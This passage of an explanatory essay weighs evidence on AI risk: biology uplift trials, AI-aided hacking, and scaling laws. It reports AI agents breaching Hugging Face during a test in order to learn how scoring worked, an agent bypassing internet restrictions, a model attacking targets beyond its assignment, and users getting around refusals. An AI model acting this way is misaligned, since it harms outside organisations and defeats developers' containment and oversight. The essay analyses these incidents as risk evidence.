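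Researchers often express the result as a ratio. If 10% of people succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it, the uplift is 2. Ratios can mislead when success is rare. An increase from one success per 1,000 people to five is a fivefold uplift, but almost everyone still fails, so the danger depends on how many people would try.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they ask them to write a plan or to work with harmless materials in a laboratory. Written plans are much cheaper to test, but a plan that impresses an expert may still fail in the laboratory. Developers often switch off a model's safeguards for these trials, because they want to know how much it could help someone who got around them.

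### Two studies from early 2024

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, ran one of the earliest trials (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Twelve teams of three played attackers, such as a doomsday cult, in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a model from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks to plan their attacks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the work. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans on a nine-point scale.

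Plans made with a model averaged 3.30 points, compared with 3.52 for plans made without one. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.64), and the experts judged none of the plans good enough to carry out. One of the two models refused so many questions that its users went back to ordinary searching.

An extra team in the study, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of any team. However, fewer experts graded its plan, and they skipped the formal review that had lowered the other teams' scores. Mouton and colleagues read the team's chat logs and found that it succeeded by reading scientific papers carefully, so who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model.

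OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. Each participant answered five sets of questions about the stages of making a biological threat, in supervised sessions of up to five hours. With GPT-4, the experts' answers scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy and the students' scored 0.25 higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

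The experts may have gained more than the beginners because they had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, rather than because of their expertise. OpenAI also noticed that participants in general found step-by-step protocols for quite dangerous agents more easily than it expected. That is not reassuring, but it counts against the idea that GPT-4 added much.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought these two studies' limitations were too serious for them to prove that the biological warnings were hype, although people often cite them as proof. RAND had only four internet-only teams, and OpenAI had about 25 people in each group it compared. Either study could have missed a moderate effect, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that there was no difference.

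### The trial behind Anthropic's stricter safeguards

Anthropic measured a much larger effect in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The company gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average. People who also had Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as high. The ratio was 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation, and had been 1.53 for the older Sonnet 3.7.

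Still, every participant made at least one mistake serious enough to ruin the plan. Anthropic acknowledged that a written exercise is a much weaker guide to real danger than its precise scores might suggest, since an attacker also needs materials, persistence and manual skill.

The company had also decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but not by much, and the groups were too small to support such a fine distinction. Each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. If the internet-only group had scored 20% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have meant an uplift of 3.15, above the 2.8 threshold.

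Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents these results as an update to RAND's, because models had improved a great deal since 2023. Models had improved, but the studies also differed in that RAND's teams had to work around refusals and Anthropic's volunteers didn't. The comparison among Anthropic's own models is better evidence of progress, because Deloitte applied the same updated marking scheme to all three models.

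### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

Nobody had yet shown that better plans lead to better laboratory work. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small experiment in which eight people carried out basic procedures. It found no uplift, but everyone did well, so the model had little room to help. A much larger trial followed in the summer of 2025. By then OpenAI's model o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as one of the trial's organisers recalls in a post for METR (2026).

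Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 had only the internet. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three main tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

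Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. This result gives no sign that the models helped, though it rests on only nine successes.

The detailed results favour the models a little more. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The model group also did better at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results after the fact and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have somewhat lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it, and the best guess is a modest benefit.

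The trial was less informative than its size suggests, because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one, but so few people finished the tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

### Why the lab result and the screen result differ

At about the same time, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices for up to 13 hours on hard biology problems that could be solved at a computer. The models were from the same generation, but this time novices with access to them were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

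| Study | Models from | Who took part | Task | Result with a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 2023 | 12 main teams of three | Written attack plan | 0.22 points lower out of 9 |
| OpenAI | 2023 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written answers | 0.88 and 0.25 points higher out of 10 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Written acquisition plan | 63%, against 25% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
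| Hong and colleagues | 2025 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% without |

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a job and struggle to put into words, such as how to recognise healthy cells by eye. Some results from the Boston laboratory fit this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because it is easier to copy someone using a pipette than to follow a written description. People with models also lost confidence in them over the weeks, while people without them grew more convinced that a model would have helped.

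But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, argue that much of the trouble was bad advice. They work at the non-profit SecureBio, and reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks with researchers at RAND. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set before assembling them. The original paper counted 56 people in the model group who requested the correct pieces, but the notebooks showed that many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their last attempt with both the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 completed the task.

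If the success rate for the hands-on part is 12 out of 56, or 21%, poor lab skills look like the main problem. If the rate is closer to 12 out of 29, or 41%, many of the failures began with bad instructions. Some of the people with bad instructions would probably have failed at the bench too, so 41% is an upper limit. The distinction matters because developers can fix bad advice by training a better model, but they may find it much harder to improve someone's lab skills.

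Another SecureBio piece, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), goes further and argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so relying on inexperience to prevent it is a poor security strategy. The Boston trial partly supports this, since more than half the novices without a model learned to grow cells in eight weeks. But only nine of the 153 participants managed all three central tasks, even though they had materials and equipment ready.

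### Why developers tightened safeguards anyway

Anthropic released Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, but said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its rules require these protections for any model that it cannot show to be safely below the level of ability it considers dangerous. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's executives said in June 2025 that they expected some successors of o3 to reach the company's "High" level for biology. OpenAI also wrote that it would not be acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough.

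The calculation is the same as for GPT-2, but the possible harm is far larger. Suppose a pandemic would do $10 trillion of damage, and filters that block dangerous biology questions cost a developer and its users $50 million a year. The filters are worth having if they lower the annual chance of a pandemic by more than one in 200,000. No trial with a few dozen volunteers could detect a change that small, so a developer that waits for a statistically significant result is in effect choosing not to act.

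The trouble with this reasoning is that it would justify nearly any precaution, because nobody can rule out a risk of one in 200,000 either. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether the laboratories' tests reflect the real danger of amateur bioweapons at all. If they don't, the developers are acting on a judgement about worst cases, and the test scores make that judgement look more precise than it is.

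Precautions also have drawbacks that a developer may not notice. David Kainer, a computational biologist at the University of Queensland, pointed out that the analysis in malicious and ordinary research often looks very similar, so strict filters may obstruct useful work (Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, relaying the Australian broadcaster ABC). The filters also may not stop much. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

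On balance, the filters look justified to cautious developers and sceptics alike only if they stay narrow. Anthropic says its own filters block only a small class of harmful information.

 

A filter that blocked every question about viruses would be a poor tradeoff, since it would hinder thousands of students and scientists for each attacker it slowed.

### What trials of older models leave open

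The Boston trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February. GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. As of late 2026, the trial is evidence about models more than a year old. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

If an old model gave substantial help in a trial, a better one probably does too, unless its safeguards have improved, but a trial that found no help doesn't rule out help from a better model. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the Boston participants, and that they handle badly worded questions much better. This makes a larger uplift likely, but the finding concerns only the quality of advice. Researchers still need to test whether novices who get good advice succeed more often. Hong and colleagues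 warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

Even a large uplift wouldn't raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. An attacker faces other obstacles, such as getting materials and avoiding the police, and few people want to start an epidemic. The Global Terrorism Database, which Mouton and colleagues consulted, lists 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the median death toll of those 36 was zero.

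### Suspected misuse in biology

The known suspicious cases mostly involve people with training. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers outside the United States had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons, and it banned the accounts. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays *The Guardian*'s reporting, describes one group that planned experiments to help a bird flu virus adapt to mammals. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics, so the plan alone doesn't prove bad intent. It is more suspicious that some of the users found ways around the safeguards after Claude refused them.

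The same report describes an alleged plot in India, where police suspected a doctor and others of using chatbots to learn about the poison ricin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them.

Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, told the paper that AI amplifies existing expertise and does not remove the need for it. If she is right, most of the trials have studied the wrong people, because a trained team with a laboratory could turn a good suggestion into a result much sooner than novices could. Novices are easier to recruit and make for a more frightening story. OpenAI's 2024 study is the only one of the five that tested experts separately, and it used GPT-4.

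Governments have started to fund research on these risks. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Silicon meets DNA* in the Hindustan Times. Part of the lab's job is to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Because up to two thirds of its funding comes from AI developers, the lab will have to show that it can publish results they dislike.

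### Spies with a programming assistant

Hacking is easier to study than biology because an attack can happen entirely on computers, and a model can attempt it by itself. The change in models' ability since GPT-4 is also much easier to see in hacking.

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, Anthropic said that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each operation.

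If human labour limits how much a spy agency can do, that share would let the same staff run five to ten times as many operations. That is an upper estimate, since people also have to choose targets and interpret what they steal. The spies also had to check the model's results, which sometimes included false claims, such as passwords that did not work or public information described as a secret discovery.

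Most of what outsiders know about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which could read the group's conversations with the model. There was no comparison group of hackers working without Claude, and a state's hackers can break into companies without it. The campaign is therefore good evidence that capable attackers found a model useful enough to rely on, but weaker evidence that the model let them steal anything they could not have stolen otherwise.

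### Tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, sceptics complained that they could not evaluate the company's claims. The UK's AI Security Institute could at least partly evaluate them, and it tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, and in six of ten in a later round.

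The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement, because if nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. It matters much more that the model could finish at all. An attacker can usually try again, and at a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had no active defenders, while a real one has staff and software that look for intruders. A failed attempt might alert them and make the next one harder.

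In February 2026, OpenAI for the first time treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" on its own scale for hacking ability, as a precaution. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out the higher level, "Critical", for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it confirmed that rating, about seven months after the first "High". It then released Astra to paying customers with safeguards that refuse advanced hacking requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

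The rating is OpenAI's own judgement, but outside tests support it. Besides Irregular's simulated attacks, the AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with its hacking filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model, without being asked, attacked simulated targets outside its assignment through software they depended on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

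Access restrictions address a different problem. A filter can block a criminal's request, but here the user had not asked for anything criminal, and a vetted customer could cause the same trouble by accident.

### The Hugging Face breach

By the time the institute published that result, agents in a hacking test at OpenAI had done something similar to a real company, breaking into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

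METR investigated and published its findings in August. OpenAI had meant about 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring software worked, and less at stealing the answers.

The damage was small next to the disasters that people fear from AI, but the models had still broken into Hugging Face's systems. The breach also shows that a harmless-sounding aim like this one can lead to a dangerous outcome. Training had rewarded these models for doing well on tests, and an outside company's computers held something relevant to the score.

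### Other disclosed incidents

Anthropic had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Mythos 5 also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

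OpenAI's agents also probed American government websites over the summer, according to the Associated Press. On 20 September another agent got past an internet restriction during training and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the affected training run and paused other work.

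These incidents differ greatly in seriousness. Asking another company's chatbot for help is roughly like a student taking a shortcut, while a human hacker could go to prison for putting a malicious package on other people's machines. But in both cases the developer had limited what the software could reach, and the limit failed.

Nearly all of this information comes from the companies or from investigators they gave access to, so the number of known incidents is a minimum. Comparisons between companies are also unfair, because a developer that never searched its records would appear to have had no incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI look worst partly because they searched theirs and published what they found.

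### Which warnings these events support

This evidence gives almost no support to the warnings about GPT-2, because OpenAI's 2019 list did not mention hacking or help with biological viruses. In GPT-4's system card, OpenAI did predict that later models would be more dangerous in both hacking and weapons, and the hacking forecast proved right within about three years. The hacking ability is well established, because outside testers have measured it. Misuse is well established too, since spies used Claude in 2025 and criminals used models from several developers against hundreds of Latin American financial institutions in 2026. As with fraud, the extra damage is still uncertain, because nobody knows how many of these attacks would have succeeded without the models.

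The same forecast is only partly confirmed for biology. Models from 2025 clearly helped novices write better plans and answer harder questions. The one large laboratory trial found no clear benefit in practice, and there is no public case of a model helping someone complete a weapon. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* adds that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself. The warning may still prove correct, and better models make it more plausible than it was in 2024, but the evidence does not yet establish it.

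The breaches during tests are most relevant to the fear of losing control raised in the 2023 pause letter. Three years after testers found that GPT-4 could not copy itself unaided, hundreds of agents coordinated an attack that their developer had not authorised and needed a week to trace. This supports the claim that developers might build systems they could not reliably contain, but not the letter's larger concern that machines might replace humanity, because OpenAI could still switch the agents off once it knew what they were doing.

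Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic set out to attack the victims, so these breaches were not criminal misuse either. Better isolation of the tests or faster monitoring might have prevented them, but better safeguards against malicious customers would not have. Preventing such breaches is therefore a more ordinary engineering problem than most of the warnings implied.

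## The case that returns from scale are diminishing

Critics of scaling mostly accept that larger language models are better than smaller ones, but they doubt that the improvement is still worth the cost. The formulas that laboratories use to plan training runs partly support this view, because these formulas have always implied that each improvement would cost far more than the last.

### The 2020 scaling law

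Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave laboratories their main reason to expect better results from larger models. The team, mostly at OpenAI, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, the size of the full GPT-2, and measured each one's prediction error on text it had not seen. When a model had plenty of text and training, its error followed a simple curve:

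L = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here L is the prediction error and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only represent the vocabulary and token positions. N_c is a constant, about 88 trillion, chosen to fit the curve to the data. The team found curves of the same shape for the amount of training text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for training computation, with an exponent of 0.050.

A curve like this is a power law, which means that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always lowers the error by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters multiplies the error by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a reduction of 5%. Doubling the computation lowers the error by only about 3%, so halving it would take about a million times (2^20) as much computation.

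Laboratories still took this as good news. The trend held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of bending, so a company could estimate how good an expensive model would be before paying for it. But Kaplan and colleagues also wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually". Their formula predicts that error approaches zero as parameters are added. Zero error would mean predicting every next token with certainty, which is impossible because text is partly unpredictable. A sentence that begins "My sister's name is" could continue in hundreds of ways.

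### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the floor. The team, at Google's laboratory DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with up to about 16 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results to this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is again the prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the floor, the error that even a perfect predictor would make. A/N^α is the extra error from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra error from training on only D tokens. The researchers estimated the constants A, B, α and β from their data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the two extra errors shrink as N and D grow.

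DeepMind also disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues about how to use more computation. For ten times the computation, Kaplan's team had advised in 2020 making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They traced part of the disagreement to a training setting that the earlier team had kept the same for every run, regardless of how much text the run used.

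To test whether a smaller model trained on more text would do better, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same amount of computation as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, whereas Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected DeepMind's published constants. They recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts, then repeated the fit. The original researchers confirmed that their software had stopped before it reached the best fit. Rounding had also made the published values less accurate.

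| Constant | DeepMind, 2022 | Re-estimate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |

The change in β largely offsets the large difference between the two values of B. In practice, DeepMind's version of the formula implied about 70 tokens of text per parameter, while the corrected one implies about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice to increase parameters and text together still holds under the various re-estimates.

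### What a hundred times the computation buys

Suppose a laboratory starts from Chinchilla, makes the model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much text. Computation then grows a hundredfold. The table below applies the corrected constants to that step and to another like it. (Rounding means that the columns do not add up exactly.)

| Parameters | Tokens | Computation | Error from model size | Error from limited text | Total error, with the floor of 1.817 |
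|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |

The first hundredfold increase in computation lowers the error by 4.4%, and the second lowers it by another 2%. If the original run cost $10 million and costs rose in proportion to computation, the larger runs would cost $1 billion and $100 billion. DeepMind's own unrounded constants would put the first improvement at 6%, so the correction makes little difference.

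(OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 is not comparable with these numbers, because the company measured it on its own code, and code is usually easier to predict than prose.)

The formula therefore implied diminishing returns from the start. Halving the extra error above the floor takes about 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the text, or 49 times the computation. Halving it again takes another 49-fold increase in computation and reduces the error by only half as much. Returns from scale are diminishing, but they were already diminishing in 2020, when the field was at its most enthusiastic.

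A break in the scaling law would be more surprising. Error would then fall more slowly than the law implies as computation increases. Outsiders can rarely check this because they need to know how much computation each model used, and the leading laboratories stopped publishing those details years ago.

The formula is also a poor guide to how much improvement is left. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of the floor at 0.03, which is as large as the distance between the floor and the model in the bottom row of the table. The constants also come from much smaller models, all trained with the methods of 2022. Better methods or cleaner text would produce a different curve.

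### Why a small fall in error can matter

Prediction error is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy for any decent model, such as the end of a common phrase or a closing bracket. The difficult part of a text, such as the answer to a sum, may be one token in a thousand. A 4.4% improvement from a hundred times the computation could therefore include a much larger improvement on the difficult tokens.

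Suppose a model used to give that token a probability of 1% and now gives it 90%. Its error on the token falls by 4.5, the natural logarithm of 90. Averaged over a thousand tokens, the fall is only 0.0045, or about 0.2% of Chinchilla's total error, even though the model has gone from almost never getting the sum right to nearly always doing so.

Small gains in accuracy on each step can produce large gains on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the task 67% of the time.

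Chinchilla itself is an example. With the corrected constants, its error should be only about 1.3% lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher, so it got nearly a fifth fewer questions wrong. (The two models differed in a few other details of their training, which may account for some of the gain.)

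A fall in a model's average error offers only limited reassurance. The error could fall because the model has become better at predicting legal boilerplate, without improving at the task a customer cares about. A scaling law predicts the average error, but nobody can use it to tell which abilities will improve or when.

### Running out of text

A laboratory with enough money can buy more chips, but the supply of internet text to train on is limited. GPT-3 and Gopher each used about 300 billion tokens of training text, and Chinchilla used 1.4 trillion. By one of DeepMind's methods, a model with ten trillion parameters would need 292 trillion tokens.

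Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the growth of training sets with an estimate of all public human-written text. They expect developers to be using roughly the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they overtrain their models, which means using more text than is efficient for a model's size. Developers have a good reason to overtrain, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a large one.

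The 2022 formula implies that once text runs short, a bigger model soon stops helping. If a laboratory trained an infinitely large model on only Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the error from model size would disappear, but the error from limited text would stay at 0.075 and the total would be 1.892. That is slightly worse than the total for the 700-billion-parameter model in the table, which had ten times as much text.

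Villalobos and colleagues describe three possible ways around the limit. Models could write some of the training text, called synthetic data. They could learn from a field with plentiful data and apply what they learn to one where data is scarce. Or researchers could find ways for models to learn more from each token. Developers can also reuse text, as DeepMind did when it went through Wikipedia more than three times while training Chinchilla, though a model usually learns less from a page each time.

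It is hard to tell from outside how well these methods have worked. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that synthetic data was still not replacing real data in pretraining. Reported parameter counts had stayed near one trillion for three years, while estimates of training computation kept rising. This is roughly what one would expect if developers had given up on ever larger models and were using the computation in other ways. But the flat parameter counts may reflect secrecy as much as size, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts or dataset sizes for several of their largest systems.

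The limited supply of public text had evidently not stopped OpenAI by 2026, when its models' prediction error began to fall much faster. The company may have used text that is not public, or found ways to learn more from the same text. Villalobos and colleagues allow for both in their forecast, which runs to 2032, so it is too early to call it wrong.

### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus argued early on that progress was stalling, in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 10 March 2022). Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers, which include language models. The essay opens with Geoffrey Hinton telling a conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. By 2022, deep learning had not replaced radiologists.

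This was a fair criticism of the models' usefulness at work. But most people who have since argued about the essay have read its title as a forecast that progress would stall. GPT-4 refuted that forecast when it came out almost exactly a year later and was much better than earlier models.

Marcus, however, told Communications of the ACM that his essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. In the same interview, he compared language models to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System One, the fast and automatic part of human thought. He thinks AI also needs something like the slower, more deliberate System Two, which he likens to older, rule-based AI.

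Marcus's claim that scale alone will not lead to general intelligence is compatible with years of rising scores. To refute it, somebody would have to reach general intelligence only by making models larger, and no laboratory is trying to do that. Developers have added reasoning training, search tools and code interpreters, so if one of their systems reached general intelligence, Marcus could reasonably reply that scale alone had not done it. His claim may well be true, but little that is likely to happen could disprove it.

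### Orion, GPT-4.5 and the end of pretraining

In November 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had fallen short of the company's expectations, and that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble. These reports concerned the abilities of successive models, so OpenAI could have refuted them by releasing a version of Orion that impressed people.

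OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, and charged about 30 times as much for input as it did for GPT-4o, its standard model. Many users liked its writing, but few saw an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Two months later OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API because the newer and much cheaper GPT-4.1 did about as well on many tasks.

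This was a harsh verdict on value for money, but it was not evidence that the scaling law had failed. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much computation as its predecessor, a modest improvement was about what OpenAI should have expected. The 2022 formula implies that a tenfold increase from Chinchilla's size lowers prediction error by less than 3%, and by even less for a larger starting model. OpenAI seems to have based its hopes on the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but better methods also contributed to that jump.

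Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, said that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. News Anyway's *Are We Approaching Peak AI* (2026), an article labelled as written by Anthropic's model Claude, quotes him on a shift from an "age of scaling" to an "age of wonder and discovery". In December 2024 he told a machine-learning conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on.

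Sutskever's claim was about pretraining, so prediction error is the right measure, and a renewed, rapid fall in error would count against him. The evidence favoured him for about a year, but OpenAI's figures for 2026 show such a fall. Unless Toby Ord is right that this fall is a measurement artefact, pretraining was still yielding gains.

Still, Sutskever was referring only to pretraining "as we know it." If OpenAI found a new way to pretrain models, he could fairly say that the old way had ended. He had been calling for more research. But a laboratory that stopped investing in pretraining because of his remarks would have made a serious mistake.

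### The reception of GPT-5

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. In *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, a Futurism article from January 2026, Landymore recalls a disappointing launch, with marginal gains on tests and many fans who found the model worse to talk to. People who took this as proof that progress had stalled were combining test scores with how much users enjoyed the product. Users' enjoyment has little to do with scale, since a developer can change how a model talks without changing its size.

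Whether GPT-5's scores seem disappointing depends on which earlier model they are compared with. OpenAI had released several reasoning models since GPT-4, so GPT-5 was compared with systems that were only months old. A 40-point gain looks less impressive when it is spread over four releases than when it arrives in one, even if the total time is the same.

GPT-5 was also a poor test of what larger models could do. OpenAI did not publish its size or how much computation went into it, and the product sent each question to one of several models depending on how hard it seemed. Google's release of Gemini 3 three months later was a better test of whether progress was stalling across the industry. Landymore writes that the release restored some faith in the industry, and that people instead began to doubt OpenAI's ability to lead it.

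Yoshua Bengio told The Guardian there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", meaning an unforeseen difficulty that nobody solves quickly, but he called this unlikely and expected progress to continue. He worried that investors had bet trillions of dollars on regular advances, so even a pause could cause a financial crash. A few months earlier, David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital had written that nothing short of artificial general intelligence would justify the investments companies were proposing.

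Cahn's standard is much harder to meet than any test score, because models could improve every year, as the scaling laws imply, and investors could still lose a great deal of money.

### Smaller models that catch up

"On the Slow Death of Scaling", an essay by AI researcher Sara Hooker, argues that smaller models have been quickly catching up with larger ones because of better training methods, according to News Anyway. In 2023, Falcon 180B was the leading model with downloadable weights. A year later, Llama 3 8B outscored it with about 4% as many parameters.

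This is good evidence that parameter count has become a poor guide to ability, but it is weaker evidence against scale in general, because scale also includes the amount of training text. Chinchilla beat a model four times its size by training on more text, as a scaling law had predicted. To show that returns from scale are diminishing, one would need to compare the total computation used to produce the small and large models. One would also need to apply the better methods to a large model, since they may help it just as much.

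If Hooker is right, the advantage of the largest models should keep shrinking. She would be wrong if the most expensive models held or extended their lead over cheap ones from the same year. The Llama example cannot settle this because it compares a new small model with an old large one, which mixes the effect of size with a year of progress in methods.

Even if she is right, large models may still be worth building. Developers often train small models on a large model's output, so some of the progress in small models may depend on large ones.

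### The AI100 report

Hooker also sat on the panel behind the latest five-yearly report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published on 10 November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's 12 main conclusions. The first is that scaling produced the main advances of the past five years, but is now "running into data and compute constraints". The panel thinks these constraints are pushing the most advanced work towards reasoning and towards computation at the time of use.

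*Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new, high-quality data is getting scarce and that the computation for the most advanced models costs too much. The study's panel expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

The headline's image of a road running out implies that progress will stop, which goes further than the panel did. The panel describes a change of approach. Its twelfth conclusion is that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented, and that the next five should be just as surprising if that pace continues. In the same year Stanford HAI, the institute that runs AI100, concluded in its AI Index that the abilities of AI systems were not plateauing. The two reports are compatible because AI100's warning is about the inputs to pretraining, while the AI Index assessed the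 systems that the whole process produces.

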